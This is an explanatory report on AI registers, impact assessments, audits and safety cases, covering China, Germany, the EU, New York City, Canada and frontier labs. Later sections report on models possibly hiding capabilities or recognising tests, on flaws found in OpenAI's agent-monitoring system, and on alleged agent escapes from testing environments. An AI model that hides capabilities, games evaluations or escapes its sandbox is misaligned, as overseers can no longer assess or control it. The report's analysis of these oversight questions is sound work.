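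The public entry is usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social network, stated that it compiles its list of trending searches by adding up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed as much. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, was more informative. It stated that it uses people's device, location and behaviour to estimate how likely they are to interact with a video, and that it adds some random content each time so that they don't see only what they already like. An outsider with enough test accounts could look for the random videos, but Douyin gave no figure to compare the result with.

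The regulator does not publish the security self-assessment, the part that would matter most to someone worried about harm. Sheehan and Du could not establish what it must contain, or even how the regulator defines security. Because the regulation emphasizes controlling the spread of information, they think the self-assessment may largely concern what people can say online. It could also cover misuse of generative models, or attacks with inputs designed to fool a system. When the regulator issued the rules, it named discrimination, higher prices for existing customers, and addiction as problems to solve, so the unpublished page about risks may cover some of these. Without the documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the self-assessments are thorough or perfunctory.

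When the regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022, news outlets ran headlines saying that China's technology companies had handed over details of their algorithms. Sheehan and Du concluded that December that filing did not appear to give the state direct access to the algorithms or their code. Officials might have struggled to use such access anyway. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their systems to the regulator.

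Sheehan and Du still see a use for the registry, since it shows officials the gaps in their knowledge and gives them a basis for demanding more information. In August 2025, the authorities ordered platforms in Beijing to publish how their algorithms work, which would have been less necessary if the public entries had already explained it. Dividing a filing into public and confidential parts also answers much of the trade-secret objection to openness, because competitors never see the confidential part. But users have to accept the government's judgement of what counts as a risk, and Chinese citizens have no role in evaluating bias under this system.

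### What two German registers leave out

Germany has no national register of AI systems, but several smaller platforms list them. In 2026, Peljto and colleagues judged the two main platforms against Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch. Her proposed form has 30 fields, nine of them about risk. The researchers turned her requirements into checklists, went through each platform as an ordinary visitor could, and marked every item "yes", "no", "partially" or, if an outsider could not find out, "no access".

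The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("Marketplace of AI Opportunities"), or MaKI, lists systems in public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems, and by May 2026 it had 115, plus 205 that were being planned or decommissioned. The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Platform for Learning Systems"), or PLS, listed 1,305 projects, with a focus on research and industry. Participation in both appears to be voluntary.

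Both did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose and the institution behind it, but much less well on risk.

| Information on risk | MaKI | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class under the AI Act | Present | Missing |
| Risks found and steps to reduce them | Present | Missing |
| The risk assessment itself, with method and results | Missing | Missing |
| Data protection impact assessment | Fields exist, but were empty for every system examined | Missing |
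| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Related fields exist, but authorities fill them in inconsistently | Missing |

The empty fields in MaKI came with no explanation. Peljto and colleagues suggest adding either the result of the assessment or the reason there is none, which seems an easy improvement. Their checklist has a "yes" for MaKI's fundamental rights fields, but they describe these fields as partially fulfilled in the written explanation, so a "yes" does not always mean that a reader will find the information. The totals also give every item the same weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment.

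The researchers could not assess a large part of the checklist. Ten items concerned how the platforms collect and review entries, such as whether institutions register a system within two weeks of starting to use it and update the entry every four months. The researchers had to mark eight of these "no access" for MaKI and five for PLS. Only authorised officials can open MaKI's entry form. PLS's form is public, and the researchers could type almost anything into its fields. They could not check either platform's encryption or access controls, but this matters less because a register has good reasons not to publish its security details.

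They also could not confirm that the lists were complete. Neither platform had an entry from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports of AI use in German law enforcement. A visitor cannot tell whether an unlisted authority uses no AI or has not registered its systems.

### The EU database

The AI Act replaces voluntary entries with mandatory ones. Providers of most kinds of Annex III systems, including the housing office's, must enter them in a database run by the Commission before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. The housing supplier would describe the system's purpose, the information it uses and its basic logic. The office would link its own entry to the supplier's and add summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments, a little like the assessments Canada already publishes.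 These are the fields that were empty or missing in Germany. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public, so the database will not fill the gap left by the German police.

The database was not open to the public when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026. The amendments that postponed the high-risk duties did not change the registration article's date, but registration probably has little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply.

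The amendments changed more for providers that judge their own systems not to be high-risk. A system used in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself. A tool that checks whether a housing application has all its attachments could qualify, but the system that decides the applications could not, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

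Under the original Act, providers using this exception still had to register. The first version of the amendments would have deleted that duty, so a provider could have avoided the high-risk rules and stayed off the public register based only on its own assessment. EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, a statement from a network of digital rights groups, describes a joint letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the deletion. Legislators kept the duty. In the European Union regulation, they call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they shortened the form to reduce costs.

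*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows two items deleted from the registration form: the summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. Providers must still state which of the legal conditions they rely on. They also have to document their assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can request that documentation.

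An outsider can therefore still discover that a provider has claimed the exception, and ask a regulator to look into it. But they can't read the provider's reasons and object, for example, that a supposedly preparatory tool actually decides the case. Leaving out the reasons seems to save providers little work, since a provider that has already written a full assessment could summarise it in a few sentences. Dropping the list of countries may be as harmful, because a journalist in Portugal who finds a doubtful entry can't tell from it whether the system is on sale there.

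### New York City's hiring law

New York City has employers publish information about their screening tools on their own websites instead of in a central register. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The law relies on the action cycle, in which applicants avoid biased tools and employers then have a reason to choose fairer ones.

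The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women to the next round, the impact ratio for women is 36 divided by 50, or 0.72. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72, keep using the tool and still comply.

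The audit may involve little inspection of the tool, because an auditor can calculate impact ratios from a list of applicants and outcomes without seeing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually access the model or its training data.

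*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what an applicant could find on employers' websites. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the sites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. When a search failed, the students had clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average. Many of the documents they thought might qualify turned out to be privacy notices, diversity statements or pay audits.

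The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants, which the law permits. But the numbers were still low after the first few months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they knew to be public by early November 2024, a total of 44.

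### Why a missing notice does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues argue that 18 out of 391 can't be read as a compliance rate of about 5%, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence.

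Suppose two employers rent the same CV-scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a writing test 25%. The law applies to this employer because the score counts for more than any other factor. The other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't have to audit or publish anything as long as it never uses the score to overrule its other evidence. Someone who applied to both would be scored by the same software and could not see either employer's weights. Recruiters at both may also apply the weights less precisely than their employers describe them to a lawyer.

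Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, which differ greatly in what they would mean legally.

| Explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not apply | Only if it is wrong about the law |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
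| It has had an audit done and is withholding the result | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Depends on whether the posting is clear and conspicuous enough |

Researchers found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers but could not tell how many of the 391 used tools covered by the law, a situation they call "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did. Even the 18 may include employers that had no duty to publish, since one posted its audit below a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to it. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not verify this from the replies.

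Readers can infer something from silence only if they know that the silent party has something to disclose. An employer that says nothing about a badly biased tool looks the same as one that reads every CV by hand, so the economists' argument that silence exposes the worst supplier fails at an earlier point here than it does for frontier models.

The published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a website is evidence for a federal investigation or a private lawsuit,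 whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. Employers may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the reports left out a fifth of all impact ratios for that reason. Most of the omitted ratios concerned indigenous groups.

A regulator with the power to ask questions could find out which explanation is true. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant who never saw a notice has little basis for a complaint. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.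 The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

Those 17 are not proven breaches, but borderline cases cannot explain so wide a gap. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would be a limited form of direct access and could help show whether recruiters treat a score as only one factor among many.

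Wright and colleagues also propose extending the law to any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and requiring employers to post audits in one common repository. The EU's approach suggests a smaller step. Employers would still judge whether the law applies to them, but those that consider their tools exempt would have to register that claim. Employers that use no tool would still file nothing, and some employers would break the rule. But an employer that used a scoring tool and stayed off the register would be in breach, whatever weight it gave the score.

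## How operators assess and reduce their own risks

A register entry can only summarise what somebody has found out about a system. The law usually leaves this investigation to the organisation that sells or uses the system, which knows it better than any outsider and has the most to lose from a bad result.

### The steps of an assessment

Most self-assessment schemes follow a procedure that engineers developed for dangerous machines and industrial plants. For the housing office it might run as follows.

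1. Describe the use. The system decides 20,000 applications a year. A refused household can appeal, which takes four months.
2. List the harms. They include wrongful refusals, overpayments that the office later claims back, and leaks of financial data.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Tests on old cases suggest that the system wrongly refuses 6% of applicants with irregular incomes. There are 2,000 of them a year, so that makes 120 households, each losing about €400 a month until its appeal succeeds.
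4. Choose mitigations. A clerk will recheck every refusal of someone with an irregular income.
5. Judge what risk remains. In a trial, clerks catch three errors out of four, which leaves 30 households a year.
6. Sign off. A named manager decides whether the office can accept that figure.
7. Repeat when the system, the benefit rules or the applicants change.

The estimate in step 3 is weaker than it looks, because the office tests the system against its own past decisions. If clerks wrongly refused people with irregular incomes, the test counts a repeat of their mistake as a correct answer. Step 2 matters even more, since a harm missing from the list never gets an estimate or a mitigation. Arithmetic can't settle step 6. One of the 30 households might lose its home during the four months, even though their combined loss of about €48,000 may seem tolerable next to the cost of running a benefit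 office.

### Canada's scoring rule

Canada has turned most of this procedure into a scored questionnaire. Federal departments must complete it for systems that make or support administrative decisions, and the score determines which safeguards they need. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
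|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 |

The department deducts 15% of the raw impact score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact), Level II (up to 50%, moderate), Level III (up to 75%, high) or Level IV (very high).

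Suppose the housing office were a Canadian department and its system had 93 raw points, 55% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, 79% of the maximum for mitigation, the score stays at 55% and the system is at Level III. One more mitigation point takes mitigation just past 80%, which cuts the score by 15%, from 55% to 46.75%, and moves the system down to Level II.

The change from Level III to Level II matters because Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision at Level III but lets the system decide alone at Level II. If a clerk needs ten minutes for each of 20,000 applications, the human decisions take more than 3,300 hours a year, about the working time of two people. The office fills in the form itself, and a difference of one point can save it two salaries and remove the human decision for every applicant.

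Level II still carries some duties. A Government of Canada (2023) assessment of an immigration system, which scored 52 raw points, states that the department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a plain summary of it. It also states that the system's rules may stay secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system, so in this case the assessment substitutes for openness. Level I requires much less. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise employment-insurance work show 30 raw points, with no peer review and no notice to the people affected. In both cases the final score equals the raw score, so neither department had earned the deduction.

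A deduction for good safeguards is reasonable in principle, since a well-managed system is less dangerous. But raising the mitigation score from 40% to 79% has no effect, and neither does raising it beyond 80%. The rule also treats all mitigation points as interchangeable, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 out of 77, or 87%, and get the full deduction. However, the deduction can only lower the level of systems near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 60% stays at Level III however many safeguards it has.

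A less conspicuous instruction in the guidance, which may do more damage, tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is strict on mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions not knowing the answer can lower the department's risk score. If the housing supplier refused to discuss its training data and the office therefore scored nine points lower, the raw score would fall to 84 points, just under 50%, which would put the system at Level II without any mitigation.

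Some parts of the scheme work against this. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publish the final results, and update them on a schedule and when the system's functions change. They may have to produce evidence for their answers. The guidance also advises them to ask their lawyers whether a supplier's trade secrets would restrict their ability to access and test the system. This consultation would reduce the number of unknown answers. But an outsider reading the published form can't tell a low-risk answer from a "don't know".

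### Risk and rights assessments under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has no comparable score. It divides the work of assessing and reducing risks between the supplier, who knows the model, and the office, which knows the applicants.

The supplier must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and revise its analysis as it collects data after the sale. It should remove risks through design where it can, then add controls for those that remain, and then inform and train the office. For example, a supplier that knows its model makes mistakes on irregular incomes should try to fix the model before it writes a warning in the manual. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define the word.

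These duties cover only the risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. They do not cover a shortage of staff to hear appeals, even though that shortage determines how long a wrongly refused family goes without money. For most Annex III systems, the provider certifies its own compliance, and no outside body examines the system before it goes on the market.

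The office carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. Public bodies have to do this, as do private firms that provide public services and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The office describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system will affect, and what specific harms they could suffer. It also describes how staff will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority.

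The shortage of appeals staff should come up here. But the office relies on the supplier's documents for technical information, and the Act lets it reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, in similar cases. An office in a city with many seasonal workers could therefore adopt an assessment written for a city with few. The Act's list of fines, as adopted in 2024, covers a provider's risk management and a deployer's everyday duties but not the rights assessment, so any penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law.

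### Yearly assessments by large platforms

The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider the algorithms that recommend content, and the company must then take reasonable and effective steps against the risks it finds.

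Unlike the AI Act, this law requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish its assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential parts. The European Commission gets the full text and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

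The cycle is slow. The first platforms assessed their risks in the summer of 2023, but the public could not read the results until November 2024. A platform could have launched and withdrawn a feature in that time. The risk categories are also so broad that two platforms can assess the same risk in ways readers cannot compare, whereas Canadian departments at least all answer the same questionnaire.

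### Safety cases

Developers of frontier models have also begun to use safety cases, a format borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

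Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models, published in August, has a similar structure. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, argues for eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide from testers. Another, supported by four narrower claims, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

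The advantage of a structured argument over a checklist is that a critic can challenge a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it. But a conclusion that depends on several claims can be less likely than any one of them. If it requires four independent claims, each 95% likely, it is only about 81% likely. When either of two safeguards would be enough, the conclusion is more likely than the claim that either one works, provided that the same mistake would not defeat both.

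OpenAI is still working towards its own safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and described how OpenAI manages a model from research, through use by its own staff, to public release.

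OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. For example, before staff can use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. OpenAI reported that it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Such delays make the review more credible, but OpenAI both writes the argument that a model is safe and decides whether that argument is good enough. On the day OpenAI published its account, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, the company's AI agents escaped their testing environments.

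| Scheme | Who assesses | When | Who checks | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The department | At design, before launch, then on a schedule | An expert reviewer from Level II upwards | The final results |
| AI Act risk management | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Usually nobody before sale; authorities can ask for documents | A short register entry |
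| AI Act rights assessment | Public bodies and some private firms | Before first use, with updates | The national authority receives the results | A summary, for public bodies |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Yearly, and before risky new features | A paid auditor, then the Commission | Reports without the confidential parts |
| OpenAI's reviews | OpenAI | Before each new stage | Mainly OpenAI, with outside testers for its most capable models | What OpenAI chooses to publish |

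### When honesty pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of being caught. A company that is deciding whether to understate a risk faces a similar calculation. Honesty pays if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone detects the understatement, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by understating.

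Suppose that reporting the true error rate would cost the housing supplier €500,000 in lost sales and extra work. The penalty for a false report is €4 million, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is therefore €400,000, so the supplier gains €100,000 by lying. Honesty becomes more profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 12.5%. A regulator could make it so by inspecting more often, or the legislature could do so by doubling the penalty.

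The law sets only F, often at a level that makes the other terms irrelevant. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, so even certain detection would not deter a developer that stood to gain $2 million from one false statement. For a platform with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum under the Digital Services Act is €600 million, and a 1% chance of paying it is worth €6 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies will estimate the penalty from what others have paid. Lawsuits and lost customers add to F. A good reputation can reduce p if regulators spend their time on companies they trust less.

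The condition assumes that the supplier knows its own error rate. If the law punishes only false statements, a supplier can avoid the risk of punishment by not running the test, much as a Canadian department can get a lower score by not having the information. Heavier fines for lying would strengthen the incentive to skip the test. The law therefore needs to require the test and punish failing to run it at least as severely as reporting a false result.

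### Harms that nobody foresaw

Even an honest company can list only the harms it thinks of. Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan scholar who helped develop outside audits of online platforms, objects that many harms of algorithms are impossible to foresee. The AI Act partly allows for this by requiring companies to list only "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

The usual reply is that operators can repeat their assessments once the system is in use. Suppose the housing system misreads weekly rents, a fault nobody predicted, and so gets one decision in 200 wrong, or 100 a year. If staff recheck a random 100 decisions every month, the chance that the first sample contains at least one of these errors is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. After six months, when staff have rechecked 600 decisions, the chance of having found one is 95%. By then the fault will have affected about 50 households, but the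 office can still pay them what it owes.

Revising a risk assessment by reviewing records works only if the harm shows up in them fairly often and someone can put it right. If people with irregular incomes stop applying because they have heard that the system refuses people like them, no sample of decisions will include them. The operator would find out only if it asked tenants' groups or compared its applicants with the local population. A developer worried about a catastrophe has to look for warning signs before one happens, such as failed safeguards that nobody has yet exploited.

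According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security perspective, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests had an eleven-month gap. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Repeating the assessment helped, and the company reported its own failure, but an earlier assessment could have relied on a safeguard that was not fully working.

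### What METR found at Anthropic

The 186-page August report, which covers February to July 2026, is a rare case where a company's public self-assessment can be compared with what it told an outsider. Anthropic gave METR, the outside testing organisation, a private version and a large amount of other internal data. On 5 November METR published a review of the report's section on automated research and a separate, wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

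METR's team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR also lists scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

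The main dispute was about the factor of two in the acceleration threshold of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes, or expects to observe, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, more computation.

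The public version of the August report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

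METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. As far as METR could tell, Anthropic had therefore understated how close it was to its own limit.

The incentive condition helps little in a case like this. The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two, so a penalty for false statements might never apply. But the company left out its uncertainty. A rule requiring the public and private versions to give the same range, as well as the same central estimate, would have prevented this omission without revealing any research method.

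METR's wider assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can examine only one part of the evidence, an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

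METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A self-assessment that relied on such polls would have been badly wrong. A company can progress only twice as fast even if its staff work 12 times faster, because someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

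Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, such as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up.

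His argument is stronger than the usual claim of trade secrecy, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk. But it justifies keeping the evidence only from competitors. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, thinks Congress should want to see the full report and should subpoena it.

METR's inquiry was also limited because Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR found the access better than it had expected. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

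Two other reviews show how much the terms of outside review can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. So an outside reviewer can improve a self-assessment without the power to order changes.

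### Outside auditors

All of these reviews depended on an invitation. OpenAI has started a similar programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They work on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

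Limited access can still be useful if assessors are allowed to look for faults. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its system for monitoring internal AI agents, as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this and cannot do so through a one-off visit.

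In September 2026 the largest companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House announced these dates on 3 December, which gives the companies four weeks to meet the first deadline.

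An audit can make matters worse if it reassures people without finding anything out. Goodman and Trehu called this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). The best-known precedent is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The Digital Services Act restricts such conflicts of interest. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

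An independent auditor can check either whether the company followed its own procedure or whether the procedure produced the right answer, and the first is much cheaper. In the housing office, the first check would mean confirming that the manager had signed the form, while the second would mean taking several hundred refusals and deciding them again. The bias audits under New York City's hiring law need not include either check.

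The six companies' auditors will start before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have little to measure a company against except its own safety policy. A company that follows a weak policy could then pass while one that falls short of a demanding policy fails. Companies can also change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to its August report. A company can have good reasons to do this, since old tests stop being informative once models pass them all. But an auditor who accepts each new threshold can't tell readers whether the company became safer or only changed its threshold.

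## What an AI system should record, and for how long

To reconsider several hundred old refusals, an auditor must know what information the housing system had in each case and which version of the model was running. Staff can write a risk assessment after the event, but they can't reconstruct thousands of past decisions from memory, so the auditor depends on the system's log.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

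Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs have three purposes: to help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor it after the sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include showing a refused applicant that the decision was wrong, although a log detailed enough to trace a risk will often help with that too.

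The Act prescribes the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police list. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not have to record faces that produced no match, which protects passers-by but makes a missed match hard to investigate. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data any other high-risk system should record. A housing supplier could log only the date and result of each decision and argue that this was enough. A regulator would probably disagree, but would have to argue from the three general purposes.

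Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. But providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years.

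Six months is a short time for the housing office to keep its logs. An appeal takes four months, so a household that appeals a month after its refusal will get its answer only a month before the logs can be deleted. Limitation periods, the deadlines for going to court, often run for years. The word "appropriate" arguably obliges the office to keep its logs for longer, but an office that worries about data protection may keep them only for the minimum.

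The retention duties also depend on who controls the logs. If the housing system runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the only full log. If the supplier rents a language model from another company, that company may hold the most detailed records. But it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the housing system, so neither retention duty clearly covers it.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties without changing their wording. However, for AI in products such as medical devices, the European Union's amending regulation lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. These include the logging requirement and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's duty to keep them. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits.

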